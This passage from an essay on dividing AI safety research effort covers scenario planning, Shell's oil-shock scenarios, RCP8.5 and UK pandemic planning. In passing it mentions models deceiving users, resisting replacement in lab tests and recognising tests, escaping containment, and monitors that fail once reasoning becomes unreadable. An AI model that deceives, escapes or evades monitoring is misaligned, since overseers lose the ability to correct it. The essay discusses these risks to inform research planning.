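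A funder should try to bring the whole field closer to the right division, even if that makes its own grants lopsided. Suppose a field has 40 people on A and 60 on B, but should have three-quarters on A. A funder who can pay for 20 more people should put all of them on A, which raises A's share to 50%. If it divided its grants three to one, A's share would reach only 46%. Several funders may notice the same gap and together overfill it, so they need to tell each other what they plan to support.

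Funders can also fill gaps left when researchers pursue credit. At the 68–32 division that Kitcher's prize-seekers reach, an extra chemist has about the same chance of the prize with either method, but adds roughly 18 times as much to the field's chance of success by building models. The absolute gain is only about a tenth of a percentage point, so it justifies only a modest incentive. The gains are much larger where a method needs a critical mass. In those cases a funder should pay for a whole team at once, because eight people funded through separate grants over eight years might each give up.

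Researchers can't always change areas when funding does. Viola (2015), in *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor*, argues that how research is divided depends on institutions and policy as well as on scientists' individual choices, and that changing methods is difficult for a trained researcher. Funders may therefore have more influence over students and new recruits than over established specialists. But training takes years, so a funder who waits until the field agrees that a neglected scenario is real may find nobody ready to work on it.

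## Has scenario planning improved decisions?

Organisations have tried for decades to prepare for futures that most of their members don't expect, usually through scenario planning. They write several accounts of how the world might change and work out what they would do in each. This is meant to widen the range of futures they take seriously and to show where a plan would fail. People who work on AI strategy have borrowed the method, so its record in business and government matters to them.

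### From nuclear war to oil

Herman Kahn developed scenarios as a planning tool in the 1950s at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that worked mainly for the US military. He used them to think through how a nuclear war might begin and unfold. He left in 1961 and set up the Hudson Institute to sell RAND's methods to companies. *'No Solution to the Immediate Crisis'* (Turnbull, 2022) describes how Kahn replaced statistics with "metaphors and historical analogues".

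One of Kahn's early clients was the oil company Royal Dutch Shell. Pierre Wack, a planner at its French subsidiary, faced two large uncertainties. Natural gas might be plentiful or scarce, and the French government might keep its rules favouring national oil companies or relax them to comply with European policy. He combined these possibilities into four scenarios, a method planners still use widely. A safety team could, for example, combine easy or hard alignment with early or late arrival of powerful AI.

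In *Scenarios*, Wack (1985) is critical of his first attempt at scenario planning. The four scenarios suggested obvious strategies that contradicted one another, and they didn't help managers choose. Describing each one as fully as a normal plan would also have almost quadrupled the work. But while studying the uncertainties, Wack noticed that some outcomes weren't uncertain. He compared them to a flood on the Ganges, which is certain to reach the towns downstream within days once heavy monsoon rain has fallen upstream. He called such outcomes "predetermined elements", and looking for them became much of his later work at Shell.

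### One exercise, step by step

In *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (2014), Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues studied three workshops on American freight transport, hosted by a state transport department, an ocean port and a federal agency. Each host wanted advice on what to invest in over the next 30 years, such as roads, railways and ports. The researchers had prepared four scenarios for the project.

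A few days before the workshop, each expert filled in a questionnaire about which investments the agency should make. The organisers then assigned each expert to one scenario at random, keeping a similar mix of shippers, carriers and officials in every group, and gave everyone a brochure describing their scenario. At the workshop, each group watched a video about its scenario and discussed what the region would need if that future came about.

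Each expert then divided 100 points among the investments according to how useful each would be in that scenario, and vetoed between one and three as wasteful. They voted with poker chips, explained their reasons and could change their votes. After lunch, the groups met to compare results. They looked for robust investments, which were useful in most or all scenarios and wasteful in none, and for investments that were useful only in particular scenarios. The experts answered the same questionnaire again after the morning session and at the end of the day.

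This procedure helps an agency see which investments depend on which assumptions, but it doesn't show how to divide a budget. Suppose a port would be useful in three scenarios and a railway only in the fourth. If the fourth scenario has an 85% chance and the others have 5% each, the railway is the better investment unless the port's benefits are more than five times as large, even though the port looks more robust. The agency still needs a probability for each scenario and an estimate of how much each investment would achieve in it. Many scenario planners deliberately avoid probabilities because they fear that managers will prepare for the likeliest scenario and ignore the rest.

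### Testing a plan against thousands of futures

Four scenarios can cover only a few of the ways a plan might fail. Robust decision making, which researchers at RAND developed later, uses a computer to test a plan against thousands of scenarios. Analysts start with a proposed plan and a model that calculates its results under any set of assumptions. They vary the assumptions together, run the model for each combination, and look for conditions that the failures have in common. Then they change the plan to deal with those conditions and test it again.

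Suppose a laboratory plans to catch misbehaviour by reading its models' written reasoning. Its analysts test the plan against 10,000 futures, varying how readable that reasoning remains, how much warning the laboratory gets before a more capable model arrives, and how many staff it can move. The plan fails in 2,000 futures, and 1,700 of those combine unreadable reasoning with less than six months' warning. The laboratory could prepare for that combination by starting work on a second way to monitor its models and deciding in advance how unreadable the reasoning would have to become before it switched.

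A plan that fails in 2,000 of 10,000 simulated futures doesn't necessarily have a 20% chance of failure, because the analysts chose which assumptions to include. Adding bleaker ones would raise the count without changing the actual risk. The results also depend on the quality of the model, since running a poor one thousands of times would only repeat its mistakes. Engineers have fairly good models of how a reservoir would cope with a drought, but nobody can calculate whether an alignment technique will work on an AI far more capable than any studied so far.

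### Shell and the oil shock

The best-known success of scenario planning is Shell's preparation for the oil crisis of 1973, when Arab producers imposed an embargo and prices quadrupled. Wack had moved to Shell's London office in 1971. Senior managers found nothing to act on in his first scenarios there, which included a continuation of existing trends, a large tax increase by oil-producing countries, slow economic growth, and a shift to coal and nuclear power.

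Wack's team then compared each oil-producing country's reserves with its ability to spend the income usefully, and concluded that no country had plenty of both. Saudi Arabia, for instance, would have had to pump 20 million barrels a day by 1985 to meet the oil companies' expectations, and would have earned far more than it could spend, so it had good reason to leave the oil in the ground. The team concluded that producers would restrict supply and that prices would rise sharply.

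In September 1972 Wack presented six scenarios. Three described a disruption to the oil supply around 1975. The other three described ways of avoiding one, and he included them largely to show managers how implausible they were. In the "three miracles" scenario, companies would find enormous amounts of oil in every region at once, producing countries would willingly use up their reserves to suit their customers, and no war or accident would interrupt supply. Shell's leaders were impressed enough to adopt scenario planning, but Wack later estimated that no more than a third of the company's critical decision centres were acting on it.

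By 1973 Wack had dropped the comforting scenarios and treated the disruption as certain, leaving open only its timing, its size and how people would react. He kept two "phantom" scenarios, in which it came five or 15 years late, to measure how much Shell would regret preparing too early. The embargo began that October, and any managers who still had doubts were soon convinced.

By this account, Shell benefited more from a correct argument about oil producers than from considering several futures. Wack was most persuasive when he ruled scenarios out, and a good forecaster could have reached the same conclusion. His phantom scenarios are a better example of planning under uncertainty because they compared the consequences of preparing too early with those of being caught unprepared.

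Shell's gains from scenario planning are hard to verify. Shell (2013) put them in the billions of dollars, from selling refineries and other installations or deciding not to replace them. But the company has an interest in reporting success, and nobody knows what its managers would have done without the scenarios.

The scenarios were also less accurate than their reputation suggests. The highest oil price in Shell's January 1973 scenarios was $6.15 a barrel, according to *A History of Energy and Societal Scenarios for a World in Transition* (Jefferson, 2022). Jefferson, Shell's former chief economist, had privately guessed $10–12 before he joined the company, and he says the actual rise was in line with what he had expected. The 1973 scenarios still covered a wider range than a study from January 1971, which hadn't considered any price above $2.75 by 1975, but the range was too narrow to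 include what happened.

Shell's scenarios also contributed to an expensive mistake. Its planners had argued in 1971 that higher oil prices would favour coal and nuclear power, and in 1973 the company bought half of Gulf General Atomics, which had designed a gas-cooled nuclear reactor. Shell later concluded that nobody could build the reactor profitably at realistic prices, and its partner bought Shell out in 1981.

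Historians disagree about how much influence Shell's scenarios had overall. According to Turnbull, the historian Bretton Fosbrook questions whether they affected Shell's strategy at all, and thinks that Wack and his admirers built much of his reputation afterwards. Turnbull finds evidence in Wack's papers that his work did influence the company. Andersson (2021) argues in *Ghost in a Shell* that Shell also used scenarios to influence governments and the public, by contrasting a prosperous world of free markets with one of conflict and state control. Wack's methods of persuasion didn't depend on being right. Turnbull describes a retreat at a French monastery where Wack and a colleague deliberately frustrated executives for four or five days to make them more receptive.

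Defenders of scenario planning often say that scenarios don't need to be accurate. A 2013 article in Harvard Business Review argued that Shell's scenarios had never really been about predicting the future. A planning method can reasonably have other aims, but this defense undermines the use of the 1973 oil shock as proof that the method works. If Shell benefited because Wack foresaw the shock, then accuracy mattered. Defenders who dismiss accuracy need other evidence that Shell made better decisions.

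Stories from other companies have the same weakness. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Scenario Planning Influences Strategic Decisions* describes how the delivery company UPS invested in retail shops after considering four scenarios, including a deregulated, globalised market called "Brave New World". Managers credited that scenario with convincing them, but they might have made the investment anyway. A 2001 study by Phelps, Chan and Kapsalis found that companies using scenario planning grew faster and had higher profits than those that didn't. But as Phadnis and colleagues point out, successful companies may be more likely to use scenario planning in the first place.

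### What experiments have found

Experiments can avoid some of these problems, but most measure what people think straight after a scenario exercise, because the results of a 30-year plan arrive too late and depend on too many other things.

In the freight workshops, the scenarios changed many opinions without making people more or less confident overall. At the ocean port, 69% of the experts' judgements had changed by the end of the day, but their average confidence was 81% both before and after. Experts who had been certain of a judgement beforehand were about half as likely as the others to change it after the morning session.

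Experts in that session also shifted their opinions towards their assigned scenario. When they changed their minds about an investment, 63% of the changes were in its favour if their group had found it useful, and 69% were against it if their group had found it wasteful. Colleagues may have caused part of this shift by persuading each other, since the experts whose opinions changed also voted on the investments. But the scenarios were assigned at random, so some experts would probably have recommended different investments if they had read a different scenario. If most safety researchers have read the same vivid story about how AI goes wrong, their priorities may have shifted towards it similarly.

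At the federal agency, 27 experts chose between committing money to specific projects and more flexible ways of investing it. After they considered all the scenarios, support for specific projects fell from 65% to 50%, and support for one of the flexible options rose from 12% to 23%. Flexibility is useful if new information will arrive in time to act on, but it can also become an excuse for delay. None of the workshops had a comparison group, so a day of discussion without scenarios might have had similar effects.

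Earlier experiments disagreed about whether scenarios make people more confident. In 1993 Paul Schoemaker found that business students gave wider ranges for quantities such as profit margins and market share after using scenarios, which suggests they had become less confident. Kuhn and Sniezek found the opposite in 1996. They asked psychology students to forecast social trends over five decades, including Chicago's murder rate, and those who read scenarios became more confident than a control group. According to Phadnis and colleagues, only the second study had a control group, though its participants also knew less about their subject than Schoemaker's did. More recently, two experiments in *Contrast effects in judgmental forecasting* (2019) found that people were more confident in a forecast based on one scenario when they also had an opposing scenario.

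Meissner and Wulf tested scenario planning on 252 graduate management students in *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning* (2013). It reduced framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when the same facts are worded differently, such as a 90% chance of survival instead of a 10% chance of death. It also improved decision quality more than traditional planning tools did. But the participants rated their own decisions, so they may only have felt that they had decided well.

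There is also some evidence that scenarios help people abandon a failing strategy. In *Overcoming strategic persistence*, participants played a business game that they could win only by changing strategy. Those who imagined different futures were more likely to switch, because they came to believe in the new strategy, although the effect depended on how well they had been doing. Because the game was designed to reward switching, the result doesn't show whether scenarios help people who don't know if they should switch, such as a researcher deciding whether to change agendas after a disappointing year.

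The clearest negative result comes from *When providing optimistic and pessimistic scenarios can be detrimental* (Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal, 2019), in which 68 business students forecast the next week's demand for six phones and tablets and divided a factory's capacity of 750 units among the products. All the students saw a graph of each product's demand over the past 20 weeks. One group, chosen at random, saw only the graphs. The other two also read an optimistic and a pessimistic scenario for each product, written in mild language for one group and strong language for the other.

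| Group | Average forecasting error | Average chance of meeting a product's full demand | Expected total sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| No scenarios | 16.9 units | 44.9% | 665 units |
| Mild scenarios | 24.3 units | 42.2% | 628 units |
| Strong scenarios | 23.4 units | 42.6% | 643 units |

The researchers had generated all the demand figures by adding random variation to 125 units, so the best forecast was always 125. The students overreacted to the latest week, and scenarios made this worse. For the steadier products, if the latest figure was 20 units above average, students without scenarios raised their forecasts by about 21 units and students with scenarios by about 30. The students with scenarios seem to have believed whichever one matched the latest figure and discounted the other. Reading about both extremes didn't make them allow for more variation in demand, and nearly all of them allowed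 for far too little. Yet they rated the scenarios above four out of five for usefulness in forecasting.

These scenarios contained no real information, because their content had no effect on the demand that the researchers had generated. A planner might learn something new from a good scenario about AI, and she has no 20-week graph to rely on. But she could easily make the same mistake with news. If she has one hopeful and one frightening story in mind, a single encouraging safety result or alarming incident may convince her that the matching story is true.

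The information people start with can also bias the scenarios they write themselves. *There Is No Such Thing As Unbiased Scenario Planning* reports laboratory and field studies in which managers, executives and postgraduates were first given a real but one-sided picture of the business world, which greatly changed the futures they then described. An AI workshop that opens with examples of models deceiving their users may therefore produce more pessimistic scenarios than one that opens with examples of models helping doctors, even if all the examples are true.

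Thinking about many futures can also make each one seem too likely. In scenario exercises described in the psychologist Philip Tetlock's 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*, experts gave the possible outcomes probabilities that added up to more than 100%. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to weight scenarios. If a planner gives each of ten mutually exclusive scenarios a 20% chance, the total is 200%. Halving every figure corrects the errors only if she exaggerated all ten equally, and she probably exaggerated the most vivid ones more.

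### Scenarios for AI

Convergence Analysis, a research group that studies AI strategy, recommends scenario planning because forecasts about AI have been unreliable. In a 2019 tournament on the forecasting website Metaculus, predictions about AI progress only narrowly beat chance, according to one analysis. Another analysis, of different questions, was more favorable but also found AI harder to forecast than many other subjects. In a later tournament, experts on existential risk and people with excellent forecasting records debated for months and still disagreed widely about the chance that AI would cause human extinction.

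Planners who put all their effort into the most likely case depend on someone having identified it correctly. Scenario planning reduces this dependence by making them consider several cases, but the people who write the scenarios have the same limited knowledge as the forecasters and may not think of the future that actually happens. For example, Shell's planners set out to describe an energy crisis and still put the price of oil far too low.

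The number of scenarios also grows very quickly as factors are added. Combining Anthropic's three levels of difficulty with three estimates of when human-level AI will arrive gives nine scenarios, which a person can work through. Convergence Analysis describes a paper on EU competition law whose five factors produce 486 combinations, and another on AI risk whose 14 factors produce 15,116,544. Convergence Analysis thinks people can usually reason through at most about four to six factors.

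Each way of reducing the number of scenarios has a drawback. The paper on competition law considered its factors mostly one at a time, which hides how they interact. For example, early arrival of powerful AI would be dangerous if alignment is hard, but might be good if alignment is easy, because people would receive the benefits sooner. The paper on AI risk asked experts how likely each possibility was and used a computer to find four clusters in their answers. This preserves some of the interactions, but the quality of the scenarios depends on the experts' forecasts, which Convergence Analysis considers unreliable.

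For *Advanced AI Possible Futures*, researchers at the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, reduced 25 factors to nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI speeds up AI research at least threefold. These questions give 512 combinations of answers. The researchers discarded those that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and grouped the rest into about ten scenarios.

The team discarded some quite plausible combinations. They left out futures in which anyone can download very powerful models and no large-scale misuse follows, because they thought futures with misuse were more relevant to policy. That is sensible if the aim is to warn officials, but it means the share of scenarios containing misuse can't be used to estimate how likely misuse is. A funder who divided grants evenly among the scenarios would probably spend too much on preventing misuse.

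Another of the nine questions is whether anyone knows a method that reliably gives an AI its developer's goals, even when the AI is too capable for people to judge its work. A government official may reasonably treat the answer as a fact to prepare for, but alignment researchers can't, because finding such a method is their job. As Convergence Analysis notes, something fixed for one actor may be something another can change. In a scenario where the method already exists, more alignment research looks unnecessary, and in a scenario where it doesn't, the research appears to have failed. Neither scenario helps researchers decide how much research to do. Scenarios for dividing research effort should therefore specify how hard alignment is and leave open whether researchers succeed.

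## What happened when climate and pandemic research favoured one scenario?

Even a careful set of scenarios can mislead people who rely on one far more than the rest. Climate researchers relied heavily on a scenario with extremely high emissions, and British officials prepared for pandemics almost entirely by planning for severe influenza, although neither scenario began as a forecast.

### How RCP8.5 became "business as usual"

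Nobody can predict how much greenhouse gas people will emit over the next 80 years, so climate researchers work from emissions scenarios. They start with assumptions about population, economic growth, energy and land use, and use economic models to estimate the resulting emissions. They then calculate radiative forcing, a measure of the added greenhouse effect in watts per square metre. Climate models use the forcing to project temperatures and rainfall, and other researchers use those projections to study harvests, floods or coral reefs.

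In the 2000s the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, wanted modellers to be able to start work before new economic scenarios were ready. It therefore picked four forcing pathways from the hundreds of scenarios already published: one high, one low and two in between. The highest, RCP8.5, reaches 8.5 watts per square metre in 2100 and implies about 4.3°C of warming. In it, coal use per person grows sixfold by the end of the century.

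In *How Climate Scenarios Lost Touch With Reality* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2021), Roger Pielke Jr. and Justin Ritchie write that the IPCC chose the pathways to cover a wide range, without judging whether the economic assumptions behind them were plausible, and then labelled RCP8.5 its only "business as usual" scenario. Readers naturally took this label to mean the future the world was heading for without new policies. Pielke and Ritchie give two reasons for the choice, neither of them about likelihood. RCP8.5 resembled the baselines in earlier IPCC reports, so researchers could compare results across decades. It also produced a signal strong enough to stand out from natural variations in the climate. A toxicologist might begin with a high dose for the same reason.

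Those are good reasons to run an extreme scenario, but not to plan around it. When the IPCC published its previous set of scenarios in 2000, it declined to say how likely each one was, arguing that nobody could know. The climate scientist Stephen Schneider argued that policy analysts would then have to work out probabilities for themselves. Analysts later relied largely on the label "business as usual" to judge which scenario was likely.

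Using Google Scholar, Pielke and Ritchie counted almost 7,200 papers that used RCP8.5 between January 2020 and mid-June 2021, or more than 400 a month. Their total doesn't separate papers that called it the expected future from those that used it as an extreme case, so it is a better measure of how common the scenario was than of how often people misused it. Hausfather and Peters (2020), in *Emissions*, objected only to the misuse, and asked researchers to stop presenting the worst case as the most likely outcome. They thought the world RCP8.5 describes was becoming less plausible every year.

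Defenders of RCP8.5 replied that it was still useful for the next few decades. Schwalm, Glendon and Duffy (2020), in *Reply to Hausfather and Peters*, called it "neither problematic nor misleading". According to Woodwell Climate's *"Worst case" CO2 emissions scenario is best match for assessing climate risk*, they argued that a lower scenario would assume emissions cuts over the previous 15 years that hadn't happened, and would therefore understate the danger. This argument is reasonable for designing a sea wall to last until 2050, but much weaker for 2100, because a pathway can match emissions up to 2020 and still be badly wrong about coal in 2080.

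Others defended the label. A reply to Pielke and Ritchie in *Climate Scenarios and Reality* (Issues in Science and Technology) pointed out that the people who developed the scenarios had been explicit about their limits, and that "business as usual" had long meant continued reliance on fossil fuels. The climate scientist Gavin Schmidt (2020), in *BAU wow wow*, was happy to drop the phrase but didn't think the change was very substantive. The phrase matters more to people who never read the technical guidance. A city council that hears "business as usual" will probably plan for that future, whatever the modellers meant. The phrase's meaning also changed as governments acted. RealClimate (2026) notes that a baseline with no climate policy made sense as "business as usual" only before such policies existed.

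### Too much RCP8.5 and too little high warming

Some critics complained that climate research was too pessimistic, while others thought it was too optimistic. In *Betting on the best case*, Jehn, Schneider and colleagues (2021) counted every mention of a temperature in degrees Celsius in IPCC reports published from 2013 to 2019. They compared the counts with a published estimate of how likely each level of warming would be if carbon dioxide reached 700 parts per million, a level that many scenarios pass by 2100.

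Warming of 3°C or more had a probability of about two-thirds but accounted for just over 10% of the mentions. Warming of 6°C or more had a 10% probability and accounted for less than 1% of the mentions. More than half of all mentions were of 1.5°C, the stricter of the two limits in the 2015 Paris Agreement.

A follow-up paper, *Focus of the IPCC Assessment Reports Has Shifted to Lower Temperatures* (Jehn, Kemp and colleagues, 2022), tracked which levels of warming the IPCC's reports have mentioned since the first. The first four rounds of reports gave roughly equal attention to warming above and below 2°C. The fifth shifted towards lower temperatures and the sixth went further, with only 14% of its mentions above 2°C. Yet estimates at the time put warming under existing policies at 2.5–2.9°C by 2100.

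Counting mentions is a crude way to measure research, and many of the temperatures counted had nothing to do with global warming. One report mentioned 8°C only three times, including once for local warming in the Arctic and once for the water temperature that suits salmon. When Jehn and colleagues checked samples by hand, 70–90% of mentions up to 4°C referred to global temperature change, but only 10–40% of those above 4°C did. The reports therefore discussed high warming even less than the raw counts suggest. The probability estimates were also dated. In a discussion of *Betting on the best case*, one of its authors accepted that newer research had narrowed the range of likely warming, but replied that the average had barely changed.

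Critics objected that Jehn's team had counted the wrong thing. One reader pointed out that almost every graph of climate impacts in the latest IPCC report included RCP8.5, so researchers were clearly studying more than 4°C of warming. On this view, 1.5°C and 2°C appear so often in the reports because governments had adopted them as targets. Another reader proposed checking how many mentions of these temperatures appeared next to phrases such as "Paris Agreement". Jehn answered that mentions of RCP8.5 had risen by only about 10% between the fifth and sixth reports, whereas the shift in the temperatures mentioned was much larger.

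Both complaints can be true because the same emissions could cause moderate or severe warming, depending on how strongly the climate responds and whether warming releases more carbon from soils and forests. Suppose a very high emissions pathway has a 5% chance of occurring and would bring a 60% chance of passing 4°C, while an intermediate pathway has a 70% chance of occurring and would bring a 6% chance of passing 4°C. The very high pathway then adds 3 percentage points to the overall risk of passing 4°C, and the intermediate one adds 4.2. A researcher who dismissed the very high pathway as implausible would still have good reason to study a world 4°C warmer.

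The complaints also concern different parts of the range. According to Climate Matters' *RCP-8.5*, researchers often contrast RCP8.5 with a future of aggressive climate action. That comparison shows what is at stake, but it leaves out the futures in between, which are more likely than either. Jehn thought the research gap was greatest between 2°C and 3.5°C. A simulation of RCP8.5 passes through 3°C on its way to 4.3°C, so climate data for 3°C may exist, but researchers still have to work out what that much warming would do to a country's farms and finances. The IPCC had noted that estimates of total damage above 3°C were rare.

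Luke Kemp, who worked on the second count, and ten other researchers took the argument further in *Climate Endgame* (2022). They called the possibility that climate change could cause societal collapse or human extinction "dangerously underexplored", and proposed research on how warming could combine with war, political instability and financial crises. More simulations of RCP8.5 wouldn't fill that gap, because they project how hot a region might become but not whether its government would survive.

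### What the newest scenarios changed

In April 2026, Van Vuuren, O’Neill and colleagues (2026) dropped the scenario that climate researchers had used widely for 15 years. *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)* set out seven scenarios for the next round of a project in which climate-modelling groups around the world run the same experiments. They judged that emissions as high as those in SSP5-8.5, the successor to RCP8.5, had become implausible because of the falling price of renewable energy, the emergence of climate policy and recent trends in emissions. They also narrowed the range at the optimistic end, because many of the old low-emissions pathways required cuts in the 2020s that countries hadn't made.

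The new High scenario has emissions "as high as plausible". Governments abandon climate policies, cooperation breaks down, and renewable energy stops getting cheaper, perhaps because countries can't obtain the materials. Van Vuuren and colleagues write that this is clearly not business as usual. Their central estimates of warming in 2100 range from about 1.5°C to almost 3.5°C across the seven scenarios. WCRP's *CMIP7 scenarios explainer* warns that warming could still exceed 4°C if the climate responds strongly, even though the new scenarios leave out the most extreme emissions.

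The group also made no attempt to match earlier scenarios, because separate standard experiments can show how the models themselves have changed. The previous round had aimed for results comparable with those of the round before, and that continuity had helped to keep RCP8.5 in use. The limited choice of scenarios is harder to avoid, because complex climate models need so much computing time that each group can run only a few, and everyone downstream has to use those. In the previous round, about five years passed between the economic modelling and the last climate simulations, so some of the years treated as future were already over when impact researchers received the data.

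Van Vuuren and colleagues still give no probabilities, because researchers don't agree on how to estimate them. They expect the highest and lowest scenarios to be less likely than those in between, but warn against treating even the Medium scenario, in which 2025 policies continue unchanged, as the most likely future. Schneider's objection still applies. Many readers will probably plan for the Medium scenario anyway, though that would be a much smaller mistake than planning for RCP8.5.

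People who had treated RCP8.5 as a prediction saw its removal as an admission of failure. Hausfather, Peters and Forster (2026), in *On the death of RCP8.5*, quote the US president's announcement that the United Nations had admitted its projections were "WRONG! WRONG! WRONG!" Experts disagree about what went wrong, if anything did. Van Vuuren and colleagues write that very high emissions "have become" implausible, which suggests that the scenario was reasonable until technology and policy changed. If so, warnings about high emissions may have helped to prevent them. Pielke and Ritchie instead trace the problem to flawed 1980s reports of almost unlimited cheap coal in China and Siberia, which would mean that thousands of researchers worked from an old mistake. Both accounts are probably partly true, but climate researchers wouldn't have needed to settle the question in public if they had kept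 their worst case separate from their baseline.

### Planning for the wrong pandemic

Before Covid-19, many experts considered the United Kingdom one of the countries best prepared for a pandemic. Hallett (2024) concluded in *Module 1 report*, the first report of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic.

British officials planned for each type of emergency using a "reasonable worst-case scenario", a severe but plausible version of it. They excluded anything too unlikely, which in 2019 meant a chance below 1 in 100,000 over the next year or two. For infectious disease they had just two scenarios, and the 2019 versions were typical.

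| Scenario in 2019 | Deaths | Other casualties | Assumed effect of countermeasures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influenza pandemic | 820,000 | 32.8 million | Left out, as too hard to predict |
| Other emerging disease | 200 | 2,000 | Contact tracing controls the outbreak |

Officials had sound reasons to worry about influenza. It had caused three pandemics in the twentieth century, from which they estimated a 3% chance of another in any year, and experts in many countries considered it the greatest pandemic threat. Officials modelled their other scenario, a new disease, on SARS, a coronavirus that killed 774 people worldwide in 2002 and 2003. But the next coronavirus could spread more easily than SARS. Despite lockdowns and vaccines, the UK had recorded more than 225,000 deaths involving Covid-19 by June 2023, over a thousand times as many as in the new-disease scenario.

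Hallett accepted that influenza deserved priority, but not that planners should have neglected other diseases. There had already been outbreaks of SARS and the deadlier MERS, both caused by coronaviruses, so a coronavirus pandemic was foreseeable. Officials assumed they could adapt their influenza plan to other diseases, but they virtually abandoned it when Covid-19 arrived.

The most damaging omission was prevention. The government's only pandemic strategy, published in 2011, started from the premise that nobody could stop a new influenza virus from spreading. Half the population would fall ill and up to 2.5% of them would die, which at the UK's 2020 population meant as many as 837,500 deaths. To be well prepared, local planners had to be able to "cope with" 210,000 to 315,000 extra deaths in 15 weeks, not prevent them.

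Neither scenario gave a reason to build a large system for testing people, tracing their contacts and isolating those infected. The small existing system was enough in the SARS-like scenario, and no such system would have worked in the influenza scenario. Large-scale tracing would have been most useful against a disease between those extremes, such as Covid-19. More funding for either scenario would have bought more specialist beds or more mortuary space, but not a large tracing system.

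Matt Hancock, the health secretary when Covid-19 arrived, told the Inquiry that planning for consequences instead of prevention was a much bigger error than planning for influenza instead of a coronavirus. He had an interest in blaming a strategy he inherited, although he had been responsible for it since July 2018. Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, only "half" agreed. He thought officials should have considered how to stop a pandemic but also needed a plan for when everything else failed. Whitty's position is more useful. A country needs hospital beds even if it has good contact tracing, and the mistake was letting one kind of preparation replace the other.

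Officials also hadn't considered how closing schools and businesses would affect children, vulnerable people or the economy, because the 2011 strategy encouraged healthy people to carry on with their normal lives and made no provision for a lockdown. The economy shrank by 25% between February and April 2020, partly because of lockdown. Similarly, halting AI development without examining the plan in advance might cause serious harm, even if halting is the right decision.

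### Why nobody corrected the plan

People had noticed many of these problems years earlier. After the mild swine flu pandemic of 2009, Deirdre Hine warned in an official review that people might read a reasonable worst case as a prediction. Mark Walport, then the government's chief scientific adviser, wrote to the prime minister in 2013 that the risk assessment did too little to encourage prevention. He repeated the point to officials twice in 2014, and told the Inquiry that he had begun to sound "like a broken record". The 2011 strategy called for flexible plans that covered more than the worst case, but officials did not change their preparations to match.

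Part of the explanation is convenience. Katharine Hammond, who ran the office responsible for the assessments, told the Inquiry that it didn't have the staff to work through several pandemic scenarios. The governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland largely copied the UK's approach, including its gaps. Scotland's version of the assessment mostly replaced the British population figures with Scottish ones. The assessments also repeated old assurances. Editions from 2008 to 2019 referred to a national plan for SARS, but when Hallett asked for it, the government couldn't produce one, and she wasn't satisfied that it had ever existed. As with RCP8.5, reusing the familiar scenario took much less effort than replacing it, and every new document that relied on it made it harder to replace.

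The confusion between scenarios and forecasts continued during the pandemic. Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry calls for 'fundamental reform' to civil emergency planning* reports that Mark Sedwill, the former head of the civil service, said the government was slow to act early in the outbreak because it focused too much on how likely the worst case was. RCP8.5 misled people who took a worst case for the expected future. Sedwill's account describes the opposite danger, that people will wait to find out whether the worst case is coming before they act.

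Hallett recommended replacing the single worst case with a wider range of scenarios for each danger. She said officials should consider how to prevent and deal with an emergency, how several emergencies might combine, what would happen to vulnerable people, and what the country could actually do. She also agreed with the Royal Academy of Engineering, which had reviewed the system in 2021, that likelihood should carry less weight because officials can rarely estimate it with confidence.

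That last recommendation needs some care, because a planner who ignores likelihood altogether has no reason to spend more on influenza, which has repeatedly caused pandemics, than on an equally deadly danger that has never occurred. When her probabilities are very rough, she can put more of the budget into things that help in many scenarios, which Whitty called "building blocks". Laboratories that can quickly develop a test for any new virus are one example.

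The UK government's 2022 assessment included more general scenarios for pandemics and emerging diseases, which Hallett welcomed but considered unfinished. In its response to the Inquiry's second report, the government said it had also significantly changed how it manages crises, and it published a Resilience Action Plan in July 2025. Better crisis management may help ministers decide faster, but the range of scenarios officials plan for still matters because it affects what equipment they buy in advance.

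### How far the comparison applies to AI

The British experience shows a weakness in one of the best arguments for worst-case research, that a solution to the hardest version of a problem also covers the easier ones. Officials held a similar belief about influenza, but they planned for the scenario with the most deaths rather than the one that would most test their ability to stop a disease. Their plan for coping with 820,000 deaths didn't include a way to prevent 200,000. AI researchers can make the same mistake if they assume that preparing for the most harmful AI also prepares them for less harmful ones. For instance, methods for containing a model that is trying to escape may do little to stop an obedient model from helping a criminal make a weapon.

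Planners may also neglect the cases between the extremes. If they consider only a future in which today's methods are enough and another in which nothing works, they have little reason to find out which methods would work on a much larger scale. AI safety seems less exposed to this problem than British pandemic planning was. Anthropic considers intermediate scenarios the most important for its research, and Arb Research found agendas aimed at several levels of difficulty.

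Convenience could still distort safety research. Suppose several laboratories test for deception using the same imaginary company, where a model discovers that managers plan to replace it. Reusing the test lets the laboratories compare models over several years, as RCP8.5 let climate researchers compare results over decades. But it may also lead them to treat one kind of deception as typical, and to keep studying it after models have learned to recognise the test.

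The comparison fails in other respects, mostly in ways that make the problem harder for AI safety. Pandemic planners could use more than a century of outbreaks to estimate how often influenza pandemics occur. Climate researchers have physical models that relate carbon dioxide to temperature, and they can check a scenario's coal use against actual coal use every year. No AI has taken control from humanity, and no established theory relates a model's abilities to the chance that it will. Jehn's team could compare attention with probability because somebody had already published a probability for each level of warming. Anyone making the same comparison with Arb Research's survey would have to choose among probability estimates that differ enormously, and the choice would largely determine which scenarios appeared neglected.

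AI safety also has less time to correct itself. Pielke writes that he and his colleagues called for the retirement of the extreme climate scenarios for almost a decade before it happened. Hallett recommended that the UK reassess its emergency strategy at least every three years. Even a three-year cycle would be slow for AI, since a scenario written in early 2023 would predate most of the models that researchers now study. Laboratories and funders that share a scenario could agree to stop using it after a set date, perhaps six months away, unless somebody makes a new case for keeping it.

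## Does studying success reveal what studying failure misses?

British pandemic planners worked out how to cope with hundreds of thousands of deaths but not how to prevent them. A planner who starts by imagining a disaster may never ask what people would have to do for things to go well. This is one argument for also studying success paths, the sequences of events and decisions that lead to a good outcome. On this view, success has causes of its own, so an analyst who studies only failures will overlook some things worth doing.

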